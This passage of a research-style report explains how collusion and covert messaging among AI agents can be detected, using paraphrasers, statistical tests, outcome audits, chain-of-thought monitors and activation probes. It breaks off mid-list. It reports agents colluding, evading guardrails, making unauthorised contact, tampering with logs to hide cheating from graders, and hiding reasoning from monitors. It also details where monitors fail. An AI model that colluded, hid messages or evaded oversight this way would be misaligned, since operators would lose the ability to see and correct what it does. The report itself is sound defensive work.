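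These senders used fixed methods and did not expect the rewriting. Agents that have time to adapt are harder to stop. Dineen and colleagues first had a separate Sol agent rewrite only the final updates in their ten Sol games, and correct choices fell from 98.8% to 45%, still well above chance. They then ran three new games with rewriting from the first round. Those agents learned more slowly but ended with 75%, 87.5% and 87.5% correct choices, compared with 100% in matching games without rewriting. Three games are too few for a precise estimate, but all three pairs reached most of the accuracy seen without rewriting.

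Motwani and colleagues had given a theoretical reason to expect this. Even a perfect paraphraser has to preserve what a message means, and an agent often has some choice over what to say. If the agent could honestly write any of four equally suitable statements, its choice can carry up to two bits however the paraphraser words it. The paraphraser could remove that information only by changing the meaning, which might break the work the agents are supposed to do.

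Paraphrasers already change meaning by accident. In Dineen and colleagues' tests, one rewrite described logs that were available as being under active review. In a real incident, that error could lead someone to wait for an analysis nobody was doing. The researchers judged that in 28 of the 160 rewritten final updates, the original stuck to the report and the rewrite kept its facts. Among those 28, correct choices still fell from 28 to 12 after rewriting, so altered facts were not the only cause of the drop.

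A rewriter can also try to expose hidden information. Anwar and colleagues trained a small model to paraphrase the coin-flip reasoning so that an outsider could use it as well as the intended reader. The paraphrasing almost eliminated the outsider's disadvantage without making the text less useful to the intended reader. An ordinary monitor could then check the paraphrased text. So far this has worked on one artificial task with a known set of code words, and nobody has shown that it works on ticket-tracker comments.

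In Dineen and colleagues' tests, clearing the receiving agent's memory was more effective than paraphrasing and brought results close to chance. The clearing has to be thorough, since remembering the last eight rounds was enough for 95.6% accuracy with Sol's updates. An operator can clear memory between separate tickets, but an agent following a week-long project needs to remember it. Clearing memory also doesn't stop agents from using a code they both already know. In one game with Opus 5, the customer's agent identified 13 of 16 connections without any memory of earlier rounds.

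### The worst case and what models do unprompted

In theory, two agents could communicate with a relative entropy of exactly zero, and then no test of their text would beat guessing. They would need to share a secret key and reproduce the innocent distribution exactly. Language models have been poor at these calculations on their own. But agents can write and run programs, and Dimgba and Williams cite work by Rippin and colleagues in which agents with tools built sophisticated systems for hiding messages. Most agents that work in code repositories have such tools, so a defender should not assume that the calculations are too hard for them.

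There is much less evidence that models hide messages when nothing in the task encourages it. In *Do reasoning models use their scratchpad like we do*, Roger (2025) looked for hidden content in the reasoning of an early version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. He paraphrased 10,000 correct solutions to maths problems, then trained one copy of the underlying model on the original reasoning and another on the paraphrases. If the original wording had carried useful hidden information, the second copy should have done worse. Karpov reports that Roger detected no encoded reasoning, and that an earlier test on a 175-billion-parameter model also found none.

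Anwar and colleagues object that such a test could miss a code that survives paraphrasing, or one that the copy trained on the original reasoning fails to learn. They also note that a paraphraser may drop a useful step, which would wrongly suggest a code. The results are therefore weak evidence that those models did not encode their reasoning. The results also come from a model writing for itself on maths problems, whereas two agents that have to communicate with each other have more reason to develop a code.

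OpenAI's agents had such a reason in 2026, and they wrote to each other in readable English. That suggests agents tend to use the easiest channel. However, the investigators' search would probably have missed messages disguised as ordinary package files. The agents also had little reason to hide their messages, because nobody was blocking readable ones. If an operator starts blocking readable messages, agents may stop writing openly.

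Dineen and colleagues' games give the best indication of where to look first. The leaks developed between agents that wrote to each other repeatedly, remembered earlier exchanges, learned whether they had succeeded and scored better if the secret got through. An operator can check for all four conditions before reading any messages.

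## Detecting collusion from messages, tool calls and outcomes

An operator that rents its models, or an auditor looking at several companies' agents, may be able to see only traces (messages, tool calls and their timing) and the results of the agents' work. They can still look for collusion by checking whether one agent's behaviour follows another's more closely than their jobs explain. This can work even when no single message looks odd, but the monitor needs many comparable pieces of work and a good estimate of how closely honest agents' behaviour would be linked.

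### One agent's words and another's choices

Suppose agent A comments on a ticket and agent B then takes one of two tasks. Over 100 runs, a monitor records whether A's comment was long or short and which task B took. The counts are invented.

| | B takes task 1 | B takes task 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A's comment is long | 40 | 10 |
| A's comment is short | 10 | 40 |

If the two agents acted independently, each cell would hold about 25 runs. Mutual information measures how far the counts depart from that:

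I(*X*;*Y*) = Σ *p*(*x*,*y*) ln(*p*(*x*,*y*) / (*p*(*x*)*p*(*y*)))

The formula divides how often each combination occurred by how often it would occur if the agents were independent, then averages the logarithms of these ratios. Here that gives 0.8 × ln(0.4/0.25) + 0.2 × ln(0.1/0.25), or about 0.19 nats. Independent agents would score zero, and agents whose behaviour matched perfectly would score 0.69.

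Ghanem makes this the main signal in his proposed detector. He would estimate it with a neural network because real comments differ in far more ways than length. In principle, the test can detect agents that pass information by choosing which true statement to make, although Ghanem expects that to be the hardest case.

Honest agents also produce dependence. Serious bugs may attract long comments, and B may specialise in serious bugs. Or B may have read A's comment and acted on it, as it was supposed to. The monitor therefore has to compare runs of the same task, and few companies have 100 such runs. Small samples can also make independent agents look dependent. With ten types of comment, ten possible tasks and 200 runs, two independent agents would show about 0.2 nats on average, as much as the pair in the table.

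*Audit the Whisper* (2025) also uses mutual information to detect collusion from traces. According to Ghanem, it adapts only within a fixed family of hiding methods, and its test environments gave agents no tools or lasting memory. Agents in a ticket tracker have both, so good test results would not show how well the method works on them.

### Shuffling the names

A permutation test can show whether a pattern depends on which agents were involved. Suppose six agents with the same job claim tickets over 60 rounds, and an average pair claims the same ticket in 9 of them. Agents A and B did so only once. The monitor shuffles the agents' names within each round, counts how often "A" and "B" now claim the same ticket, and repeats this a thousand times. If the shuffled counts average 9 with a standard deviation of 2.8, the real count is about 2.9 standard deviations below that average, which suggests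 that A and B are avoiding each other's tickets.

A monitor can solve the small-sample problem with mutual information by also calculating it on shuffled data to see how much appears by chance.

The test assumes that innocent agents are interchangeable. A security specialist and a designer rarely pick the same ticket, so the monitor should shuffle names only among agents with similar skills and permissions. The test also misses any habit that all the agents share, because swapping their names then changes nothing. A shared login like the one at OpenAI may leave the monitor with no reliable names to shuffle.

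The strength of this evidence also depends on the number of pairs. If clashes are independent from round to round, an innocent pair has about a 0.07% chance of clashing at most once. Six agents form 15 pairs, so the result would still be surprising. A hundred agents form 4,950 pairs, and about three of them would clash this rarely by chance.

### Timing, tool calls and who reads what

Ghanem's detector also measures the length and regularity of the gaps between an agent's messages, and the variety of its tool calls, expressed as entropy. An agent that always reads a ticket, comments and closes it has an entropy of zero, while one that uses four sequences equally often has an entropy of two bits. A sudden rise or fall in entropy may mean the agent is using its tools for something else.

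Many harmless things change these figures, though. A slow test suite lengthens the gaps between messages, a software update can alter every agent's sequence of calls at once, and two agents on the same hourly schedule will look synchronised. If a service records times only to the minute, the monitor can't detect finer timing patterns.

A monitor can use the audit log to build a graph of which agents read each other's work. It draws an arrow from agent A to agent B whenever B opens something A wrote, then looks for agents with unusually many arrows or for arrows that no task requires. Ghanem plans to compare his detector with a simpler graph method that links agents to the tools they use and flags outliers. Graphs work even when messages are disguised, and could identify a coordinator like the one on OpenAI's main board.

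Graphing which agents communicate requires logs of reads as well as writes, which is one reason to follow CISA's advice to log both. The graph works badly where everyone reads everything, as on a small team's ticket board. An agent that manages a project will also be at the centre of the graph for legitimate reasons, and two colluding agents that exchange one short note a week will look like any other pair of colleagues.

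The easiest test to set up is to give a language model the whole transcript and ask whether the agents colluded. Dineen and colleagues' games showed that this can fail badly when agents disguise their messages. It is more likely to work when agents discuss their plans openly on a channel the model can read.

### Ghanem's combined detector

Ghanem proposes feeding several of these measurements, along with tests of wording, into a classifier that produces a single suspicion score, because agents that avoid one test may still be caught by another.

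Ghanem also plans to test the detector against an opponent that changes how it hides its messages after each round, to lower the detector's score while still conveying a minimum amount of information. He would report the detection rate for up to eight rounds, because a detector that does well against a fixed method may fail as soon as agents change their method. The planned tests involve 4, 8 or 16 agents that bid in auctions, review each other's submissions or review code.

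Ghanem has not yet reported any measurements. In his August 2026 manuscript, he labels all the numbers in the result tables as placeholders that real results must replace. The design is sensible, but nobody has shown that the combination catches more collusion than its parts do separately, or how quickly an adaptive opponent would defeat it.

### A ticket tracker with a known best result

An auditor can find evidence of collusion in outcomes without understanding the agents' messages. If some agents work for themselves, the team's results may suffer or other agents may lose out. To measure that loss, the auditor needs to know how well the team could have done. *COLOSSEUM* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) presents simulated workplaces where the auditor can know this, including one modelled on Jira.

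Each agent in the Jira simulation acts for an engineer, whose skills and free hours only that agent knows. The tickets consist of small tasks, such as reviewing or testing a change, and everyone can see the effort, priority and skills each task requires. The agents talk for several rounds, then each claims one task or none. The team's score is

score = bonus for tasks claimed + bonus for priority − cost of the work − penalty for duplicate claims.

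A task costs more when the engineer's skills fit it badly or when it takes more hours than the engineer has. In one run with Claude Sonnet 4.5, two agents wanted the same one-hour review. It would cost one of them 1.12 and the other 1.75, so the agent with the higher cost suggested that the other take it. Honest agents in this game have to discuss who takes which task, so such talk is not suspicious in itself.

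The researchers measure harm as regret. A team's regret is the best possible score minus the score the agents achieved. If the best possible score can't be calculated, the team's result in normal operation can be used instead. A single agent's regret is how much more it could have earned by choosing differently while the other agents' choices stayed the same.

Coalition advantage is the average regret of the agents outside a suspected coalition minus the average regret of those inside it. A positive figure means the suspects came closer, on average, to their own best results than the other agents did to theirs. If two suspects have regrets of 1 and 3, and the other four agents have regrets of 4, 5, 5 and 6, the averages are 2 and 5 and the advantage is 3.

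### Nineteen models and a private channel

The main experiment tested whether agents would start to collude if they could talk privately. Nakamura and colleagues gave two randomly chosen agents a channel that the others could not see. The prompt did not mention collusion and presented the private channel in the same way as the public one. In a second condition, the prompt told the pair that they were a secret coalition and should maximise their joint reward. The researchers ran 19 models on ten versions of the problem and compared both conditions with runs that had only a public channel. GPT-5.4 scored the conversations for collusion from 0 to 5.

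| Change from runs with only a public channel | Private channel, no instruction to collude | Private channel and an instruction to collude |
|---|---|---|
| Models whose coalition advantage rose | 11 of 19 | 15 of 19 |
| Models whose collusion score rose by at least 1 point | 2 of 19 | 15 of 19 |

Nakamura and colleagues conclude that most models tend to collude when they get a private channel, because 11 of the 19 models showed a rise in collusion. But if the channel had no effect, about half the models would still show a rise by chance, and 11 or more would do so about a third of the time. The instruction to collude clearly had an effect, since there is only about a 1% chance that 15 or more models would show a rise without one.

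Significance tests in the paper's appendix support the more modest conclusion that the private channel reliably changed how the agents talked, but they do not show that it changed what the agents did. Across the 19 models, the channel raised the collusion score by 0.51 points on average, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.35 to 0.71. Coalition advantage rose by 0.31, but the interval ran from −0.52 to 1.19, so the true effect could be zero.

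GPT-4.1-mini may be an exception. Its advantage had risen a lot in the first experiment, so the researchers chose it for a longer test with 50 problem versions instead of 10. In that test, its advantage rose by 2.18, with an interval from 0.07 to 4.30. Nakamura and colleagues call this result exploratory, since picking a model for its high score makes another high result more likely, particularly if the 50 versions include the original 10.

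It is also unclear whether the higher collusion scores reflect anything harmful. In one private conversation between agents with no instruction to collude, an agent said which task it was taking and suggested that the two avoid duplicates, which is what the team needed them to do. The private channel gave the pair extra room to talk as well as secrecy, and the researchers acknowledge that they can't fully separate the two effects. Giving the pair a second channel that everyone could read would have helped separate the effects.

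### Agents that planned to collude but didn't

Some agents agreed to collude but then chose tasks that did not help them, which Nakamura and colleagues call "collusion on paper". In the Jira simulation, they told two of six Kimi-K2-Instruct agents to form a coalition, but the pair gained little. To test whether other agents had already taken the best tasks, the researchers let the pair choose first. This made no significant difference, and the pair did not take the better tasks available to them.

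In other runs, when colluders tried to influence their colleagues by claiming authority or offering favours, their own regret sometimes rose to more than two and a half times its usual level. This happened because both colluders chose the same task and incurred the penalty for a duplicate claim.

A monitor that only reads messages would wrongly report that these agents colluded successfully, and one that only measures outcomes would miss the attempt. Operators have reason to care about the attempt because a more capable model might succeed. When agents gain an advantage with no sign of collusion in their messages, the cause could be hidden collusion or, especially in a small number of runs, luck.

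The collusion score was also a poor predictor of which models gained. Across the 19 models, the correlation between the change in score and the change in advantage was −0.24 without the instruction to collude and −0.14 with it, and neither differed significantly from zero. With only 19 models, the analysis could have missed a moderate relationship.

Agents could also gain without deceiving anyone. Telling the pair of Kimi agents to maximise their joint reward raised their advantage more than telling them to deceive and manipulate others. A monitor that searches transcripts for lies could therefore miss the more successful coalition.

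### What the language model judge picked up

To check GPT-5.4's scores, three people each read 36 transcripts without knowing which condition they came from, and rated them on the same three questions. They agreed fairly well on the simplest question, whether collusion had occurred, with a reliability of 0.76 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). On the most detailed question, about attempts to persuade, deceive or manipulate agents on other channels, reliability was 0.51.

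The model's ranking of the transcripts correlated with the typical human rating at 0.67 on the simple question, and at 0.37 and 0.42 on the other two. Nakamura and colleagues found no significant difference in how well the model and an individual person matched the other raters, although 36 transcripts are too few to rule out a sizeable one. Because people disagreed about what counted as manipulation, an operator would probably do better to ask a model judge a plain question and have a person read the transcripts it flags.

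The scores may partly reflect how much agents talk. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote short, direct messages and its score did not rise, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote longer messages, was more willing to coordinate, and scored higher. The scores also depend on the judge. GPT-5.4-nano, a smaller model, gave lower scores and found fewer signs of collusion.

### Coalitions that cost the team nothing

Measuring the team's loss doesn't reveal collusion when colluders take a larger share of the reward without reducing the total. Nakamura and colleagues tested this in a simulated hospital network, where some agents schedule patients for their departments and one agent distributes supplies. They told some coalitions of agents to increase their own reward while leaving the overall result unchanged.

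Coalitions that included the supply agent usually came out ahead, while overall regret, on a scale from 0 to 1, stayed between 0.04 and 0.09, about the same as for honest teams. When coalitions with the supply agent instead tried to damage the overall result, regret rose to between 0.16 and 0.3. An auditor who watched only the hospital's total performance would have caught the sabotage but missed the other coalitions.

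Coalitions made up only of departments did worse because they controlled less. The researchers recommend watching influential agents more closely. In an office, these might be agents that assign tickets or approve code.

Coalition advantage can reveal a coalition that does no overall damage, but the auditor has to know which agents to compare. The researchers chose the colluders in these experiments, so they knew. A company would have to test many possible groups, with the same risk of chance findings as in a permutation test. It would also need a clear measure of each agent's reward, which is available when an agent claims one ticket in a single round but not when it works on a shared document for a month. Ghanem adds that a channel carrying very little information may leave outcomes almost unchanged, so measuring regret would not help.

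### Letting a monitor read the private channel

Nakamura and colleagues also tested a monitor as a remedy. In 40 pairs of Jira runs with GPT-5.4-mini, agents told to collude used a private channel with or without the monitor, which ran on the same model. When the monitor detected agents agreeing which tasks to claim or leave for each other, it reported this on the public channel. The average coalition advantage was 3.80 without the monitor and 0.42 with it. The 95% confidence interval for the reduction runs from 0.7 to 6.1, so the monitor probably helped, but by an uncertain amount.

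Every pair in this test had been told to collude, so the result does not show how often the monitor would flag honest agents. It might do so often, because it was told to flag any private agreement about tasks, even one that only avoided duplicate work. The monitor also had access to the private channel from the start, whereas a company may first have to find that channel, as OpenAI did.

Checking agents' claims against a shared record can expose false ones without proof of collusion. In a meeting-scheduling simulation, some agents spread a false claim that a colleague was unavailable. Other agents believed it in 8 of 40 cases, but in none of 40 when they could also see a record of the colleague's real availability. A company that keeps calendars could run the same check, and investigators could start with any false claim that several agents repeated.

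### Whether strange language means concealment

Agents sometimes develop wording that outsiders can't follow. Simulations by Emergence AI, a New York company, provide a useful test of whether this is a sign that the agents are hiding something. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) introduced the company's platform as a way to study agents over weeks instead of minutes. In a later run, Emergence placed ten agents in each of eight simulated worlds for 16 days. Seven worlds each used a single model and the eighth used a mixture.

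*AI agents invent their own language to shut humans out* (Fernández de Lis, 2026) reports that within days, the researchers could not understand a large share of the messages in some worlds. The share approached 55% for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 50% for GPT-5.5, exceeded 40% for Claude Opus 4.8, reached 20% for DeepSeek v4 Pro, and stayed below 5% almost throughout for the Qwen and Mistral models.

The headline of that article attributes a motive to the agents, but the expressions that researchers deciphered don't support it. "Clean null" meant a verified absence of a signal, "name-first" meant taking responsibility for a claim by attaching one's name to it, and "cold read" meant an independent check to settle a dispute. Agents used each term hundreds of times or more. The terms concern checking claims and holding agents accountable, which would be unexpected subjects for a language meant to avoid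 oversight.

SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Did Not Invent a Secret Language* (2026), a commentary on Robert Booth's report in the Guardian, argues that the agents were compressing their messages, not encrypting them. One Claude agent described a document as "a paper that ate three cold hands and got more honest each time." A reader who knows what a cold read is can work out that the document had survived three independent reviews. The simulation gave agents a reputation system, which may explain why so many of the new terms concerned trust. Baronchelli's *Sharp transition towards shared vocabularies in multi-agent systems* (2026) notes that nobody told the agents to invent expressions or rewarded them for it.

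A separate experiment suggests that pressure to be brief can have the same effect. In *GlossoGen* (2026), agents with different information and a limited message budget handled a simulated emergency. Given that limit and a chance to review their performance afterwards, some models developed languages that were no longer English. New agents could learn these languages, and in some cases so could models too weak to invent one. A monitor might therefore be able to learn a group's language from its earlier messages.

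The Emergence figures also show that a single strange message is weak evidence that an agent is hiding something. Suppose half of the GPT-5.5 agents' messages were unreadable even though none of those agents were hiding anything. Finding an unreadable message would then only double the odds that its author was hiding something, even if agents with something to hide wrote only unreadable messages. In practice the odds might not rise at all, because agents that want to avoid notice have good reason to write normally.

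The Emergence agents may still have colluded. *AI agents collude to bypass guardrails, a new study shows* (Angelo, 2026) reports that agents in the company's eight simulations teamed up to get around safety restrictions. The evidence for that has to come from what the agents did, because their vocabulary alone would not show it. To test whether the vocabulary was connected to the evasion, researchers could check whether agents used the coined terms more often while evading a restriction, or less often when they believed that people were reading. They could also give a fresh model the earlier messages and see whether it could then understand the later ones. According to SmarterArticles, Emergence had announced the full transcripts but not released them as of 23 September 2026, so outsiders could not yet run either check.

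## Monitoring agents' reasoning and internal activity

An agent's messages and tool calls show what it did. An operator can sometimes also examine how the agent came to do it, using the reasoning the model wrote before acting or the numbers it computed along the way. For example, the agent that left the first note on OpenAI's message board had reasoned that an agent elsewhere might have the file it needed. A monitor that read this reasoning could have recognised an attempt to contact another agent, even if the note had looked like an ordinary package file.

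### From the log to the alert

A chain-of-thought monitor usually works in four steps:

1. The program around the model saves the agent's written reasoning, together with its tool calls and their results.
2. A second language model reads this log and compares it with a list of behaviours to look for.
3. If the second model finds something serious enough, the system sends an alert with the passage that caused it.
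4. A person reads the passage and decides whether to stop the agent.

OpenAI tells its monitors to look for problems including deception, cheating, data theft, sabotage and attempts to bypass safeguards. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a monitor finding something concerning, and the most severe alerts page someone at any hour. If the paged staff can't rule out a real problem within another 30 minutes, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. On 27 June, however, the on-call staff knew about the message board and advised letting the run continue. OpenAI is also working on stopping tests automatically when nobody responds to the page.

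*Monitoring Monitorability*, a paper presented at the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, found that monitors with access to a model's reasoning outperformed those with access only to its actions. Longer reasoning was usually easier to monitor. The paper describes leading models as generally but not perfectly monitorable, so even a good monitor will miss some misbehaviour.

The monitor also needs a log that the agent can't change. OpenAI found that some of its agents had tried to erase or alter their own records to hide cheating from automatic graders. The agents described this very openly in their reasoning, and OpenAI saw no case where tampering with the record of tool calls affected what its monitors read.

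### OpenAI's test with hindsight

Before the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI monitored written reasoning mainly when its own staff used coding agents. It has since extended the monitoring to training and testing. OpenAI says its current system would have caught the first relevant activity and paged its security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face, which it dates to 11 July.

This test relied on hindsight, because OpenAI already knew which runs mattered and what the agents in them had done. A monitor built after an incident may recognise that incident much better than the next one. OpenAI doesn't say how many harmless runs the monitor would have flagged in the same week. If staff had received dozens of false alarms, they might have taken longer to act on the real one. Outside investigators did not check the claim.

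OpenAI ran a similar test on a model that reviews certain tool calls before they take effect. In preliminary experiments, the model would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each recording OpenAI tried. A more demanding test would fix the monitor's settings first, then run it on incidents its designers had not seen, mixed with ordinary work.

### Measuring unauthorised messages during training

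OpenAI also looked for the origins of the behaviour by reviewing the written reasoning, actions and final outputs from millions of recorded runs in past training and testing. It found that serious unauthorised communication rose sharply during one training run while the overall rate stayed roughly level. OpenAI plots the serious cases on an enlarged scale, which suggests that they remained a small share of the total.

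Agents also probed their surroundings more often as training went on, especially when a tool they expected was missing or broken. Probing sometimes helped them complete the task and earn a reward, which made them more likely to probe again. An operator that tracked how often agents probed during training could have noticed the increase before testing the finished model.

These measurements were retrospective too, and OpenAI says that hindsight made its reviews better at finding the kinds of behaviour seen in the incident. They also depend partly on what the model wrote down. If a model kept contacting other agents but stopped mentioning it in its reasoning, the measured rate could fall while the real one stayed the same. The actions would still be in the log, but a reviewer would have less help interpreting them.

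### Models that need to write less

Researchers have worried for some time that chain-of-thought monitoring might not last. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) called it promising but imperfect and possibly fragile, and urged developers to consider how their decisions would affect it.

In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) studied two abilities that could make it harder to monitor a model through its written reasoning. One is solving problems without writing any reasoning, which leaves a monitor with nothing to read. The other is controlling what goes into the written reasoning, which could let a model leave out what a monitor needs to see. They found that models that predicted text better after their initial training were also better at solving problems without written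 reasoning. Some changes to a model's design also improved this ability. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, and training on text written by other models could both increase a model's control over its reasoning.

The finding about reinforcement learning is less reassuring than OpenAI's earlier report that models had surprisingly little control over their written reasoning, and had less after more training beyond the initial stage. Wang and colleagues call the two abilities imperfect measures of how easy a model is to monitor, since a model that can leave something out may not do so. They still expect monitoring to become harder as models become more capable.

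The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reached a similar conclusion from tests of leading models before their release. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, "some faster than we anticipated." Models can solve harder problems without written reasoning. They are also better at leaving out content when told to, and at evading a monitor that sees only their actions.

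A Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), says that AISI instructed the models in these tests to leave content out of their reasoning, and has no figures on how often they do so in normal use. Even when instructed, the models had difficulty keeping this up over very long stretches of reasoning. In the simulated sandbox escape test, one recent model refused to take part in most runs even with its safeguards switched off. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions. AISI still considers monitoring useful, but it sees no sign that the trend will reverse on its own.

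The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes OpenAI's documentation, which describes a "substantial decrease" in the monitorability of the recent GPT-6 Astra compared with earlier models. OpenAI found that Astra could evade its reasoning monitors, mostly in tests where it was instructed to. OpenAI saw no evidence of hidden messages in the reasoning, and inferred that the risk may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning. Overall, Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to break security and safety restrictions.

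None of these tests was about agents contacting each other, and a limit to tasks that need little reasoning is less reassuring for such contact. An agent needs very little reasoning to leave a short note in a ticket, far less than to plan an attack on another company. In Karpov's tests, models hid short sequences of numbers in ordinary answers with their separate reasoning switched off, so a monitor would have had no reasoning to read. An agent still has to make a tool call to post the note, so a chain-of-thought monitor should also record actions, even when the reasoning looks harmless.

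### How an activation probe works

A monitor that reads a model's internal activity does not have to rely on what the model writes. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for each piece of text. An activation probe is a simple classifier trained to recognise patterns in these numbers that go with a certain kind of behaviour. Researchers had already used probes to detect deception by single agents, and Rose, Cullen and colleagues (2026) applied them to groups of agents in *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*.

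They first recorded activations from agents that they had told to collude and from honest agents. They put the numbers on a common scale and fitted a logistic regression, a standard method for separating two groups. This gave each position in the list a weight. The list of weights, *d*, represents the direction in which colluding agents tend to differ from honest ones. A new agent with activations *z* gets the score

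*s* = *z* · *d*,

which means multiplying each activation by its weight and adding up the results. Suppose the weights are 0.6, 0 and 0.8. An agent with activations 1, 2 and 0.5 scores 0.6 + 0 + 0.4 = 1.0, while one with activations −0.5, 2 and 0 scores −0.3. Real lists contain thousands of numbers, but the calculation is the same and takes little computing.

As a check, the researchers trained another probe to separate two random groups of honest agents. It did little better than guessing, so the method does not find a difference between every pair of groups it is given.

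### Combining scores from several agents

An operator that suspects a group of agents of colluding needs to combine their scores into one. Rose and colleagues compared five ways of doing this. The simplest takes the highest score in the group. Another, which they call Deception Split, was designed for groups of four in which two agents collude. It subtracts the average of the two lower scores from the average of the two higher ones. The scores below are invented.

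| Scores of the four agents | Highest score | Deception Split |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1, 1.7, 0.3, 0.1 | 2.1 | 1.7 |
| 2.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.1 | 2.1 | 1.0 |
| 2.1, 2.0, 1.9, 1.8 | 2.1 | 0.2 |

All three groups have the same highest score, but two agents clearly stand apart from the others only in the first group. In the last group, all the agents score high, perhaps because their job involves discussing fraud. Deception Split would not raise an alarm for that group, but it would also miss four agents that were all colluding.

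Deception Split has a statistical justification. Suppose that honest agents' scores vary independently around a common average with standard deviation σ, and that colluding agents' scores vary around a higher average. A likelihood ratio can then compare the best explanation with a colluding pair to the best explanation without one. Its logarithm is *S*²/(2σ²), where *S* is the Deception Split. With σ = 0.6, the scores in the first row are about 55 times as likely under collusion, those in the second row 4 times and those in the third 1.06 times. The ratio uses whichever of the six possible pairs fits best, so it tends to exceed 1 even for honest groups, and the operator has to set the threshold from runs known to be honest. The independence assumption is also doubtful, because agents in a group read the same conversation.

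The other three methods use more information. One feeds the spread and average of the scores into a second classifier. Another ranks the agents by score and trains a classifier on their activations. The third, Activation Alignment, ignores the scores and measures how similar the agents' activations are. It could help if exchanging hidden signals changes how agents process a conversation without making any one agent look suspicious.

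Rose and colleagues know of no test that is best in every case, and think that probably none exists. Using the highest score works well when one colluder gives a strong signal, but combining the signals is better when several colluders give weak ones. The operator doesn't know in advance which case it will face, or how many agents are involved.

### Three test settings

Rose and colleagues built NARCBench to test whether probes still work in situations unlike those they were trained on. The wider framework, HELIOS, covers the probes, the ways of combining them and the statistics behind them. The researchers used four open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Oxford Engineering's *How can we tell when AI agents are secretly colluding?* identifies them as versions of Llama, GPT-OSS, Qwen and DeepSeek.

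| Setting | What the agents do | Runs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORE | Four agents vote as a committee, and colluders steer the vote | 100 | AUROC of 1.00 for every model |
| TRANSFER | Six other kinds of task, including code review and stock trading | 72 | Well above chance, but less reliable |
| STEGO | Two of four blackjack players share hidden signals | 40 | AUROC of 0.99–1.00 for the best method on each model |

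Half of the runs in each setting contained collusion. The researchers trained the probes only on the committee votes, then applied them to the other settings without retraining. In the blackjack games, one player counted cards and used ordinary table talk to tell a partner when to bet more. The two privately agreed on a new code before each game.

Claude models did much worse when they read the same table talk. Oxford Engineering reports that Claude Sonnet 5 flagged every game, including the honest ones, when told to look for suspicious behaviour. When the researchers gave a Claude judge examples from the committee votes, it caught 11 of the 20 colluding games. With so few games, its true detection rate could be between about 32% and 77%. The comparison with the probes is reasonably fair because the examples came from the probes' training data.

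The results were weaker on TRANSFER, which is closer to office work. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the best method caught only 38% of the colluding runs. At the same false-positive rate, Activation Alignment caught every colluding run in the blackjack games. But that test included only 20 honest games, and a detector that raises no false alarms in 20 games could still have an actual false-positive rate of up to about 14%. An operator with thousands of runs a day would need a much larger test.

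The agents in NARCBench also had no tools, so they could not read tickets, edit documents or leave notes for agents that ran later. The results therefore don't show how probes would perform on an agent whose prompt contains 50 tickets written by other people.

The colluding agents had also been told to collude, so a probe may have learned to detect such an instruction, or recent planning with a partner, rather than collusion in general. The check with two groups of honest agents doesn't rule this out, since neither group was told to collude.

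### Choosing the best method afterwards

The figure of 0.99 to 1.00 is the AUROC of whichever of the five methods did best on each model. Selecting the best method this way inflates the result, because every measured AUROC contains some luck and the highest of five is likely to have had more than the rest. Suppose all five methods had a true AUROC of 0.80. With 20 colluding and 20 honest games, each measurement would typically be off by about 0.07. If the five errors were independent, the highest of the five measurements would average about 0.88.

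This much luck can't explain a score of 0.99 on all four models, so the probes clearly detected something in the blackjack games. A bigger problem is that the best method varied by model and task, and an operator has to choose one before it knows what collusion among its own agents looks like. The researchers could have estimated how much this hurts detection by choosing a method on one setting and reporting its score on another.

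An operator can also reduce its dependence on a single measurement by combining evidence over time. HELIOS includes a method for this, in which the monitor starts with a value of 1 and multiplies it after each interaction by a number that reflects how suspicious the interaction looked. This number must average no more than 1 for honest agents, so the chance that their running value ever reaches 100 is at most 1 in 100, however often the monitor checks. If the alarm is set at 100, a colluding group that doubled the value each time would trigger it after seven interactions, when the value reached 128. Rose and colleagues have not yet tested the method on a large scale, and it would take longer to catch agents that collude only occasionally.

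### Collusion without instructions

Rose and colleagues tested their probes on agents that colluded without being told to. In a task adapted from Shi and colleagues (2026), two agents had to accept or reject each other's work, but a fault in the message limit kept them from sending enough information to check it. Some agents accepted the work anyway. The researchers classified 229 of 480 rounds as collusive and applied probes trained on the committee votes.

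| Method | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Classifier on ordered activations | 0.73 |
| Activation Alignment | 0.64 |
| Deception Split | 0.51 |
| Classifier on the spread of scores | 0.50 |
| Highest score | 0.49 |

Three of the five methods did no better than guessing, including Deception Split, which had been the best on TRANSFER at a 1% false-positive rate. An operator that chose it for that result could have ended up with a useless detector.

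Claude Sonnet 5 read the agents' explanations for the 229 rounds and found that they put the collusion into words in only 2. Colluding agents may rarely mention it, but Rose and colleagues can't yet say whether these agents colluded on purpose or just judged badly. If most judged badly, there was no agreement to mention and nothing for a probe for collusion to find. The experiment shows that probes trained on instructed collusion may not work in other cases, but it is weak evidence that agents collude without saying so.

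Agents might also behave differently if they know about the monitor. Rose and colleagues cite work by Das and colleagues (2026), who told colluding agents that someone was watching them. The probes still ranked colluding runs above honest ones about as well as before, but the share of colluding runs they caught at a fixed threshold could drop sharply. An operator would therefore need to check the threshold regularly, even if the AUROC stayed high.

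### Agents that exchange internal states

Some developers let agents pass internal states directly to each other instead of writing messages, which leaves no text for a monitor to read. Companies have a reason to adopt this method, since one such system reportedly used 50% to 80% fewer tokens (pieces of text) and ran three to seven times faster than agents that wrote to each other.

Kaur, Chari and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Transcript*, built a monitor for such systems. It records each internal state that one agent passes to another, along with what the receiver does next, and then makes up to three checks:

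1. It measures how far the state differs from those that agents exchange in innocent work.
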